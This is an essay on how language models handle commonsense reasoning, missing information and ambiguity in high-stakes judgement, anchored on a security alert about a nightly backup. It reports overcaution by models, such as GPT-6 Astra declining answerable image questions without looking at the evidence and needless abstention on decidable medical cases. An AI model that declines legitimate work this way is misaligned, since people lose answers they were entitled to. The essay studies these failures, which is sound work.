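# Limits of commonsense and expert reasoning in language models for high-stakes judgement

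## What a judgement consists of

A judgement is a choice of action based on uncertain evidence, where no rule settles the answer. A nurse makes one when deciding which patient should see the doctor first, and so does a loan officer with an incomplete application. They rely partly on common sense, which consists of everyday facts that usually go unstated, such as that people sleep at night. They also rely on expertise, which comes from training and from having seen many cases. Language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, can now do a good deal of both kinds of reasoning. Organisations have begun to use them as agents that operate tools and take several steps towards a goal. It is harder to establish whether anyone should trust their judgement than whether they can do mathematics, because a proof can be checked line by line. A judgement may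 look sound but be wrong, and even a sensible one can turn out badly by chance.

Computer security makes a good test case because the same event can be innocent or disastrous. At 3 a.m. an administrator account, which has control over many of a company's machines, starts a backup program on a file server, and an automatic rule raises an alert. Someone in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and responds to attacks, must decide whether this is routine work or data theft. The hour doesn't settle it, because companies run backups at night when nobody is using the files, and a thief might pick the same time to avoid being noticed.

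One real alert of this sort comes from a detection rule for Restic, a free backup program, in *PUA* ("potentially unwanted application"; Mbeiri and Poudel, 2025). The rule searches the command that starts Restic for particular wording, such as an instruction to set up a new store at a cloud address, and marks a match as high severity. The only known false alarm it lists is legitimate use of Restic for backup, which is the program's purpose.

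Intruders do use Restic. The DFIR Report's *Nitrogen Campaign Drops Sliver and Ends With BlackCat Ransomware* (2024) reconstructs a November 2023 attack that began when a user downloaded a fake copy of a network tool. About six hours later, the intruder had a domain administrator account, which controls a whole Windows network, and was running Restic on the file server to copy shared folders to a machine in Bulgaria. Huntress' *Data Exfiltration and Threat Actor Infrastructure Exposed* describes a February 2026 case in which the intruder scheduled a script for 02:30 under the name "Recovery Diagnostics" and ran Restic under the file name winupdate.exe. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, followed the next day.

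Both intruders also used PsExec, a Microsoft utility that administrators use for ordinary work. Security professionals call attacking with legitimate tools "living off the land" (LOTL). *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from four other countries, explains why it is hard to detect. Many organisations keep no record of what normal activity looks like, and default logs omit details that would distinguish an attacker from an administrator. Security staff also tend to work apart from the IT staff, who could often tell them whether the activity was legitimate.

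### Five steps

The person or model handling the 3 a.m. alert has to do five things, seldom in a neat order. Distinguishing them is useful because you can't tell from a wrong verdict alone where the reasoning failed.

One part of a judgement is supplying the facts that the alert leaves unstated. The alert contains an account, a time, a machine and a command. Without noticing, an analyst adds that a sleeping administrator cannot type, that a job from last week's schedule can still run under that person's name, and that companies rarely change their backup software overnight without telling anybody.

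Common sense can't supply other facts, such as whether this company uses Restic or who owns the storage at the other end. The analyst has to notice that these facts are missing and look them up. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026), twelve working analysts had half an hour to sort true alarms from false ones in six old cases from their own SOC, using their usual tools. In one case, a machine was probing the network, which looked hostile, but the company's asset database showed that it was the company's own vulnerability scanner. All twelve got that case right. Afterwards, though, participants often complained of "missing information", when nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or the database. So an analyst can err by not noticing that a fact is missing, or by treating it as unavailable when a single search would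 find it.

The next step is to estimate how likely theft is, given this account, this hour and a storage address that nobody has seen before. General knowledge is not enough for this. An expert knows, for instance, that several ransomware campaigns, including some by the Conti and DarkSide operations, used a similar copying tool called Rclone, which is recorded in MITRE ATT&CK (2022), a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It is at least as important that the expert has some idea of how many nightly backups are harmless.

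After estimating the probability of theft, the analyst still has to decide whether to dismiss the alert, phone the administrator, pass the case to a senior colleague or cut the server off the network. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A 5% chance of theft easily justifies a phone call but may not justify disconnecting a hospital's file server. Each action has an action threshold, the probability above which acting does less harm, on average, than not acting.

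The last part of a judgement is recognising when the verdict is unreliable, so that somebody else can check it. Stated confidence helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the answer is right. It is not clear that professionals are good at this. The analysts studied by Moosmann and colleagues classified 60 of 72 alerts correctly, but gave a correct explanation for only 22 of those 60, and neither confidence nor experience was a good predictor of who could explain their verdicts. Moosmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the analysts worked by intuition. They may be right, but the analysts had about five minutes per case, and people in a hurry write poor explanations of things they understand. The study also covered only twelve people in one SOC. It still shows that a correct verdict can rest on reasoning that nobody could check or reuse.

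### Ambiguous, incomplete, expertise-dependent

A situation can be hard for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ too.

A case is ambiguous when the available facts support more than one reading. Suppose the administrator has left a note in the work log: "moving the finance share tonight". That could mean a move to a new server down the hall or to a storage provider outside the company, and the alert fits only one of those. Asking the administrator would settle it.

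Evidence is incomplete when a fact that would decide the matter is missing. In the February 2026 intrusion, the backup command read its list of files from a text file, which Huntress could not retrieve before the machine went offline. The remaining logs cannot show for certain which files the intruder had selected, so an honest analyst has to leave that question open.

A judgement is expertise-dependent when all the necessary information is on the screen but only a trained reader can see what it means. In the same intrusion, a command gave winupdate.exe settings with names like RESTIC_REPOSITORY. A layperson would think Windows was updating itself, but a specialist would see that a Windows updater has no use for a Restic repository and that somebody has renamed the program.

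Real cases mix these, but a test that contains only one kind can make a model look better or worse than it is. For example, a model with extensive knowledge of malware may do poorly when a case calls for a simple question.

### What makes the stakes high

With the 3 a.m. alert, dismissing a theft is a far worse mistake than waking an administrator over a real backup, because the company can lose its data rather than some sleep and goodwill. But an unnecessary shutdown can also do serious harm, so the harm of a mistake has to be judged for a particular action and not for "caution" in general.

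Some of the damage is also irreversible, because copying can't be undone once a file has reached a server abroad. Encrypted files may be recoverable from backups, which is presumably why the attackers target backups too. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review of the security firm's investigations, describes criminal groups in 2025 as aiming at "recovery denial".

Errors may also come to light late. In the 2023 intrusion, ransomware arrived about 156 hours after the first entry, so an analyst who had recognised the Restic run as theft would have had about six days to prevent the encryption, though not the loss of the copied files. Mandiant puts the median time that intruders went undetected in 2025 at 14 days, up from 11, but that figure covers espionage as well as extortion, so it is only loosely comparable. Analysts also cannot learn much from a mistake they hear about weeks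 later, or never.

### Counting the errors

A false negative is a real case that the analyst or system misses. A false positive is a harmless case that it flags as real. Recall is the share of real cases that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are real. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real.

Base rates in security can be tiny. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were what they call benign triggers, where the rule correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason, as a routine 3 a.m. backup would.

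Suppose a system examines 100,000 alerts at that base rate, catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly escalates 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Escalated | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Dismissed | 1 | 98,990 | 98,991 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Recall is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Precision is 9 out of 1,009, or about 0.9%, so the analyst who receives the escalated cases finds more than a hundred false alarms for each real attack. Overall accuracy is 99%, but it is worthless as a measure here because a system that dismissed every alert would score 99.99%. For half of the escalations to be real at the same recall, the system could escalate only about one in 11,000 harmless alerts. Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection in general in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that, on reasonable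 assumptions, the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

In the supercomputing data, a single attack can set off many alerts, so a SOC that misses one usually gets another chance to catch the attack. One break-in through a badly configured database in November 2021 produced more than a thousand alerts. But Yang and colleagues found that 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts. The table omits these false negatives, so a recall figure that counts only alerts overstates how well the system detects attacks. The centre also runs an unusually open network, so the exact percentages may not carry over to an ordinary company.

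### From logic to Winograd schemas

Of the five steps, supplying unstated facts is the one that early AI researchers found unexpectedly hard. They wanted to write knowledge down as logical formulas and let a program derive the consequences. But classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can never remove a conclusion, whereas in everyday reasoning it can. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), we conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Reasoning about actions is harder still. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, and *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) restates it as the problem of how to avoid listing everything that an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example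 of a red object in a house that is painted blue and then moved to the garden. From two rules that give the effects of painting and moving, a program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, since nothing rules out that the move changed its colour. One can add a "frame axiom" for each such non-effect, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. People seem instead to assume that things stay as they are unless there is evidence otherwise. This assumption has endless exceptions (the object might fall into paint during the move), which monotonic logic cannot accommodate. Researchers built non-monotonic logics that can, and the technical problem is now more or less solved. The wider philosophical puzzle of how a reasoner works out which facts are relevant is still disputed.

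In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing common sense with Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, where the change switches what a pronoun refers to. If city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", "they" are the councillors; if "they advocated violence", the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, and the test's creators tried to exclude pairs that word association could settle. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that people score around 95%, while guessing scores 50%. At a 2016 competition the best of six programs scored 58% on a related set of pronoun problems. On the original schemas, *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, at 57.1%. Language models reached 72.5%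 in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Kocijan and colleagues, several of whom had helped to create the test, concluded that passing it did not prove common sense. Word association could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences, and the models' results dropped significantly when other researchers tightened the scoring and controlled for knowledge that had leaked in from training text. Models that chose the right referent also often failed to choose the right explanation. This last finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the twelve SOC analysts had the same trouble with their own alerts.

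## Everyday facts that go unstated

Winograd schemas test common sense by asking what a pronoun such as "they" refers to. Newer tests ask for advice, which is closer to what people want from a language model, and leave out the fact that decides the answer. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) includes the question "Should I walk or drive my rental car to the return lot?" and adds that the rental agency is just across the street. Models often recommend walking, although the car has to be at the lot to be returned.

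The question of whether to walk or drive to return a car to a nearby lot looks like thousands of others about short trips, and distance settles nearly all of those. Models therefore give the usual answer, which is to walk because it is quick and saves fuel. But the car has to end up at the lot, and a customer who walks there arrives with only the keys. Noticing this requires thinking about what the trip is for, and nothing in the wording prompts that. Tang argues that models have the necessary knowledge but fail to activate it.

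An analyst can make the same mistake with the 3 a.m. backup, by calling it routine without checking whether the company uses Restic.

### How much the missing fact counts

A question similar to the rental-car one went viral in February 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, brought up the frame problem, since the models had missed the unstated fact that mattered. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, then put the question to 53 models, and 42 of them answered that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require driving the car in, but still recommended walking. Two Perplexity models recommended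 driving, but their stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes.

Sonnet's reply doesn't fit the explanation that the model never considers the condition. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the condition affects models' answers. They tested seven models whose output probabilities anyone can inspect, placing the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recording how strongly each model favoured "walk" or "drive". For comparison, they asked about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine if the shop is near. If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, it would favour "drive" equally strongly at every distance.

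In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened with distance. The curve for the car wash had much the same shape as the curve for the coffee shop, but was lower by a roughly constant amount. Six of the seven switched to "drive" between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. So the need to bring the car has some effect, but a short distance can outweigh it, even though that need should rule out walking. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

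### BrainBench

Tang's benchmark from March 2026 goes beyond short trips, with 100 questions covering 20 types of failure, five questions for each. In one type, the obvious solution requires the device that is broken, as when someone with no internet connection wonders whether to google the troubleshooting steps. Others involve an observer who can't see the target from where they stand, or a remark that makes no sense if taken literally. Tang put the questions to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI with no further instructions, and another model graded the answers. The highest score was 80.3%, from Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which lets a model write out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-4o and its smaller version both scored 39.7%. Tang reports ten runs per question, but the results total 300 answers per model, which matches three runs per question.

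Questions about trips that require bringing an object were one of the two hardest types, with an average score of 40%. Guessing between walking and driving would be right half the time, but GPT-4o got none of these questions right, so Tang's description of the average as "near chance" understates the problem. GPT-4o was quite consistently applying a rule to cases where it doesn't hold.

Extended thinking added only about three points overall. Tang also finds that it made some types of question worse, and suggests that models reason their way from a correct first answer to a wrong one. This may be so, but the evidence is weak because each type had only five questions, so a single question can account for a 20-point drop.

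Tang also translated the questions into Chinese to see whether the failures came from English phrasing. The average score fell from 66.6% to 64.0%. Six models did worse, one did the same, and Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking rose from 77.3% to 83.3%, the highest score in either language. Changes this small and uneven are weak evidence that Chinese is harder for the models, but the models clearly make the same sort of mistake in both languages.

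BrainBench has no human scores. Tang assumes that any adult would answer its questions correctly within seconds, but the car wash test casts some doubt on that. Wunderlich had a polling company put the car wash question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% said to drive. The respondents chose between two buttons with, in Wunderlich's words, "no time to think", so many of them probably skimmed the question, but people who skim still make much the same error as the models.

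### When the condition does not apply

Every question in BrainBench contains a trap, so a model could do well by distrusting the obvious answer. Li and colleagues show how to detect this by changing a question so that the obvious answer is correct. If the errand at the car wash is to buy a gift card, the car is irrelevant and walking is right, but a model that has only learned to say "drive" in such cases will still say it.

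They wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios in which a change of a few words removes the unstated condition, for instance by turning a heavy couch into a lamp. Their measure is

S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often the model picks the action that the condition calls for when the condition applies, and p(R) is how often it picks the same action after they have removed the condition. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always says "drive" gets every question of the BrainBench kind right and scores 0. Here are four of the ten models, with the human raters who checked the scenarios (the differences come from unrounded figures):

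| | Condition applies, p(A) | Condition removed, p(R) | Difference, S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

All ten models produced more false positives (applying a condition that was absent) than false negatives (missing one that was present). A test made up only of cases where the condition is present cannot detect false positives. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score in the first column but ranks fourth of the ten on the full measure. The human figure is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed.

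Proposed remedies also do poorly on the same check. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, including one that told the model to list the conditions that must hold for the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations gave a reliable improvement, of about four points. For GPT-5.4, listing conditions did not change p(A) and raised p(R) by five points. A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's p(R) by 31 points, as if it made the model treat every question as containing an obstacle.

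A prompt that works when the question is asked on its own may also stop working in a real product. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a short prompt that set out the steps of reasoning led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer "drive" in 100 of 100 trials. When the same text was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind commercial services use, the model answered "drive" in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be there.

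### Famous puzzles made trivial

A model's tendency to answer a familiar question instead of the one asked is easiest to see when the question resembles a puzzle that appears many times in its training data. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each to make the answer obvious, calling the results "unpuzzles".

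One of the originals has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons on an island. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, because each meeting either leaves the difference between the numbers of any two colours unchanged or changes it by three. For only one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their difference must be zero too. The differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of three. The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all the chameleons end up maroon.

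OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it used the method for the original problem. It found that the original contradiction no longer arose and stopped there, without identifying that purple and yellow could pair off.

All ten models did worse on the unpuzzles, the easy versions, than on the original puzzles. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, and even the best model, o3, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. To test whether the familiar wording caused the drop, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting with the same logic. For example, they replaced chameleons with football fans who switch teams. Every model they tested improved, GPT-4o from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%.

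The wording triggers part of the failure, but for some models it's the smaller part. On those 64 problems, o1 scored 77% on the originals, 50% on the unpuzzles and 59% on the rewritten versions, so moving the problems to a new setting recovered only a third of the loss. Malek and colleagues conclude that models imitate their training data "rather than performing true reasoning". That seems too strong for o3, which did slightly better on these 64 unpuzzles than on the originals.

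A model can also recognise a changed condition and then reason that it doesn't apply. Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle is about how a breeding pair multiplies, but *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is "permanently infertile". A model without step-by-step reasoning answered that the number of rabbits stays the same. A reasoning model rejected that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. The puzzle stated that the rabbits were infertile, so stating a missing condition does not guarantee that a model will use it.

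### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations, and includes some trick questions. The best models have now reached its human baseline. The test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. An early copy of the SimpleBench site gives 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and a later leaderboard has Gemini 3 Pro Preview on top at 76.4%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports 81.9% for Claude Fable 5, against 83.7% for people. By November 2026 the site had struck out "Still Surpasses" in that title and the statement that people outperform every tested model, probably because of Claude Fable 5.1, which Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists at 86.6% in September.

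Whether a model scores just above or below the human score of 83.7% matters little, because that figure comes from nine people who answered 25 random questions each. If all 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, and it is wider in practice because some people are better at this than others. Both Fable scores fall within that margin. The people also had at least high-school mathematics, so they don't quite represent the public. The best models now seem to do about as well as a small group of attentive adults.

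### Is it common sense or test-taking?

Someone who needs a car washed wouldn't ask whether to walk there. A reader who assumes that the person asking is sensible may suppose that getting the car there is already arranged. A wrong answer then comes more from giving the asker too much credit than from lacking common sense. A reader who has seen a few of these questions starts looking for the catch, which is a test-taking skill. SimpleBench's standard prompt includes an instruction to pick "the most realistic answer", a hint that ordinary users don't give.

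This is partly right, and the tendency of models to apply absent conditions supports it. But requests people actually make also have unstated conditions. A nearby pharmacy may be unable to fill the prescription, and a cheap copy shop may have no authority to certify a document. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on conditions of this sort, among others. The models averaged between 82% and 93% on them, depending on the type, compared with 61.5% when an object had to be present at the destination. Viral questions therefore exaggerate how often models fail on plausible requests, though the remaining error rate is not small. Trick questions also have a real counterpart in security, where intruders deliberately mislead. The intruder who renamed Restic to winupdate.exe presumably expected anyone who saw the name to assume it was a Windows update.

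A more basic objection is that people don't agree on what common sense is. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) had 2,046 people rate 4,407 statements, with about 23 people rating each. They said whether they agreed with a statement and whether they thought most others would. Twelve of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it. Nguyen and colleagues scored each person and each of 35 models on how often they sided with the majority and how often they predicted it correctly, and combined the two with a geometric mean. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people, while 25 of the 35 fell below the human median. Most of these models are now old, so the ranking matters less than how much the humans varied. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it makes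 no sense to compare models with a single level of "human performance", and cite audits in which new annotators contradicted up to a quarter of a benchmark's answers.

This objection applies much more to some questions than to others. Whether a car can be washed while it sits at home has a correct answer, even if 28.5% of people get it wrong, but whether success is mostly showing up is a matter of opinion no matter how many people agree. The objection is stronger for questions about what a remark implies or how somebody would feel, where a model's wrong answer may just be a minority view. A fair test has to check first whether people agree. Li and colleagues did this and dropped 41 of their 141 candidate scenarios, some of them for other reasons such as unnatural wording.

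### What newer models get right

Several of the failures in these tests have disappeared or nearly disappeared. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% on BrainBench, compared with 39.7% for GPT-4o, and the eight models averaged 95% on questions about exponential growth, which many people find counterintuitive. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the original car wash question correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's runs. When Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in July 2026, it did not typically miss the condition in any of their 100 scenarios. Exposure to the original question during training can't explain success on a hundred new scenarios, although the question had been circulating for months by then and may have entered some models' training data.

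Some models still overlook that a task requires an object to be present. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47% of its attempts at such scenarios. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models correctly said to drive 46% of the time on average. Li and colleagues did not test the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, so this weakness may have shrunk since.

The newest models still fall well short of people when the unstated facts are in a picture. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (October 2026), from the AI company Elorian, presents 522 tasks built with Scale AI, 288 with images and 234 with video clips. One task is to tell whether the people around a light aircraft in a photograph of a hangar are visitors or crew. The open access panels show that they are crew. Another task is to tell from a flag which way the wind is blowing. Answers are free text and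 count only if they meet every point that human graders set out in advance. A group of 20 people scored 93.1%. The best model, GPT 6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%.

Twenty people is again a small sample, but no plausible sampling error could explain a 40-point gap. Disagreement about common sense can't explain much of it either. People did worst on the questions about social understanding and context, as one would expect if those are partly matters of opinion. They still got 89% of those questions right.

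It's less clear that these errors come from a lack of common sense. In one task, asked whether a plough's chains were bearing its weight, three leading models said on every attempt that the chains hung slack. They may know that a loaded chain is taut but have misread the photograph. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) traces 73% of all wrong answers on its elementary tasks to visual perception, though the top five models solve those tasks at least 96% of the time on a single attempt. Scores on Elorian's test are also rising fast, from 30.0% for GPT 5.6 Sol to 53.6% for GPT 6 Astra.

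## Missing information and ambiguous requests

An analyst reviewing a 3 a.m. backup may not know who owns the storage account that received it. Handling a missing fact like this takes three abilities: noticing that it is missing, judging whether it matters, and asking for it. Tests often don't measure these separately. Logs are always incomplete, so an analyst who stopped at every gap would never close an alert, and many missing facts don't matter. If the company has never used the backup program Restic, the analyst should escalate the alert regardless of who owns the account, but if the company runs Restic every night, the owner's identity may settle the case.

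### Gaps that matter and gaps that don't

*ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when missing information matters, using medical scoring systems. These systems add up points for a patient's findings and classify the patient by whether the total reaches a threshold. One system, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

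When a record leaves some findings out, the total could lie anywhere between a lowest value L and a highest value H. With T as the threshold, a case is

- complete if L = H;
- incomplete but decidable if L ≥ T or H < T;
- undecidable if L < T ≤ H.

A 65-year-old man with atrial fibrillation has high blood pressure and has had a stroke, but he doesn't have diabetes or heart failure. If his record includes all of this, he has 3 points and is at high risk. If it mentions only the stroke, he has at least 2 points, so he is at high risk whatever the missing information is. (His total is between 2 and 5. Watanabe and colleagues print 3 to 5, but this error doesn't change his risk category.) If the record mentions none of these conditions, his total could be anything from 0 to 5, and the right answer is "Unable to determine".

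A physician wrote 94 cases like these for 16 scoring systems. Each of eight models first had to explain the systems and was then tested only on those it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the rules can't account for its errors. On complete records, every model got at least 93% right. On incomplete ones, accuracy depended on the kind of gap and on the prompt. The plain prompt asked only for a verdict. The warning prompt told the model to think step by step, said the user would go to prison over mistakes, and asked the model to answer "Unable to determine" if in doubt.

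| | Decidable, plain | Decidable, warning | Undecidable, plain | Undecidable, warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| o3-pro | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
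| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Premature judgement, a verdict that the available information can't support, was the much more common failure. Watanabe and colleagues classified 125 wrong answers from a third prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no warning. In 102 of them, the model had filled in missing information with a plausible value. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had to say whether a man's pancreatitis was severe, which requires three abnormal findings out of eight. Four were normal and four were missing. The model wrote that three of the missing four would have to be abnormal, but it treated this as unlikely because the known results looked good, and answered that the case was not severe.

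GPT-5.2 made the opposite mistake with a newborn's Apgar score, where 7 or more counts as normal. It declined to answer because one item was missing, even though the known items already added up to 7 and the missing one could only add points.

Across the 24 combinations of model and prompt, those that did better on decidable cases tended to do worse on undecidable ones (Spearman rank correlation −0.45, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings). Watanabe and colleagues conclude that models raise or lower their general readiness to abstain instead of checking each case. This would explain why a prompt that prevents premature judgement also causes needless abstention. The warning about prison leads models to treat any gap as a reason to abstain, but decidable cases have gaps too. To tell the two kinds of case apart, a model has to work out the lowest and highest possible totals, and the warning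 doesn't include an instruction to do so.

Llama 4 Maverick fits this account well. The warning raised its score from 14 to 19 correct on the 22 undecidable cases but lowered it from 17 to 13 on the 21 decidable ones. However, DeepSeek-R1 was the only other model that did worse on decidable cases with the warning than with the plain prompt. Five models stayed the same and GPT-4o improved. Much of the correlation therefore seems to arise because some models abstain more readily than others under any prompt.

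One could also object that the models read the records the way doctors write them. Doctors often leave out conditions they have ruled out, so a reader may reasonably take an unmentioned stroke to mean no stroke. This defence is fair for the man with atrial fibrillation but not for the man with pancreatitis, because a reader can't assume the results of four blood tests. Watanabe and colleagues didn't test any people because they considered human performance to be "theoretically 100%", so their study doesn't show how often busy doctors make the same errors.

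### Declining to answer

Earlier tests mostly measured whether a model abstains, meaning it declines to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when its weight isn't given. Larger models did hardly better than small ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the same models without it, although they became more accurate on answerable questions. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this happens because the training rewards definite, correct answers.

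It's less clear that reasoning itself makes models worse at handling missing information. In ClinDet-Bench, asking for step-by-step reasoning, with no warning in the prompt, made all eight models better at recognising undecidable cases. But *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tested models that plan a robot's actions, found that the GPT-5.4 models abstained less when they reasoned more.

A prompt describing when not to answer made the models tested in AbstentionBench abstain more, with no significant rise in needless abstention. This looks better than the ClinDet-Bench result, but AbstentionBench may be the easier test. In its adapted maths and science sets, for example, the answerable questions have no missing information, so a model can score well by abstaining whenever it notices that information is missing.

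The newest models are often good at declining questions they can't answer, but some now decline too often. *EarthRecord* (2026) put questions about satellite images to AI agents, including 12 that the available evidence could not settle. Over three runs of each of those 12, Claude Opus 5.5 declined 35 times out of 36 and GPT-6 Astra all 36 times. But GPT-6 Astra also declined in 38.8% of runs on questions that asked it to recognise something in the images, compared with 4.2% for Opus 5.5. It usually stopped after about two tool calls, mostly without opening an image. Opus 5.5 consistently answered 12 of the 25 questions that Astra always declined, so for at least those 12, the evidence was available and Astra hadn't looked at it. The SOC analysts who complained of missing information that was in their own database made a similar mistake.

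*EarthRecord* has few unanswerable questions, but *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) also found that abstention depends more on the model than on the question. When the correct option was on the list, eight recent models abstained at rates from 0% to 63%. Replacing it with a wrong option raised those rates by only five percentage points on average. A high abstention rate alone is therefore not a sign of good judgement. The small increase doesn't prove that the models judged badly, though, because a model that can't identify the correct answer can't detect its removal.

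### Choosing what to ask

A model that detects missing information must still work out what to ask for. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that one extra fact would make solvable, and models choose the right question from a list. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the task is to find how many she has now. This gives y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1. The problem is underspecified because y depends on x₀, which is unknown, so the right question is how many eggs Janet had at the start.

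The best models chose the right question for more than 90% of the school maths problems, but none reached 50% on logic or planning problems, where finding the missing fact can mean tracing back through many rules. A simple program that searched up to ten steps deep found the right question for 99.8% of the logic problems. The models did no better on the subset they could solve when given the missing fact, so difficulty with the logic itself doesn't explain their failures.

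Li, Kim and Wang also found only a weak correlation between noticing that information is missing and identifying what is missing, ranging from 0.09 for logic problems to 0.29 for maths equations. Noisy scores on individual problems lower the correlation, so the two abilities may be more closely related than these figures suggest. All the models were from 2025 or earlier, but a newer paper describes a similar difficulty. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) reports that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing fact.

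### One reading out of several

QuestBench covers underspecified requests, which nobody could carry out without another fact, but leaves out ambiguous ones, whose words allow several readings that somebody could each carry out without more information. The administrator's note about "moving the finance share tonight" is ambiguous, and a reader who thinks of only one destination has no reason to ask. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, robot planners abstained in 41.3% of tasks where the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but in only 2.6% of tasks where the instruction could refer to more than one object.

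Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one, bypassing the discussion by which people would normally decide. They include vague terms such as "tall", which have one meaning but no sharp boundary. They accept that a model often has to choose a reading to be useful. The harm comes when someone else should have made the choice, or when the user never learns that there was one.

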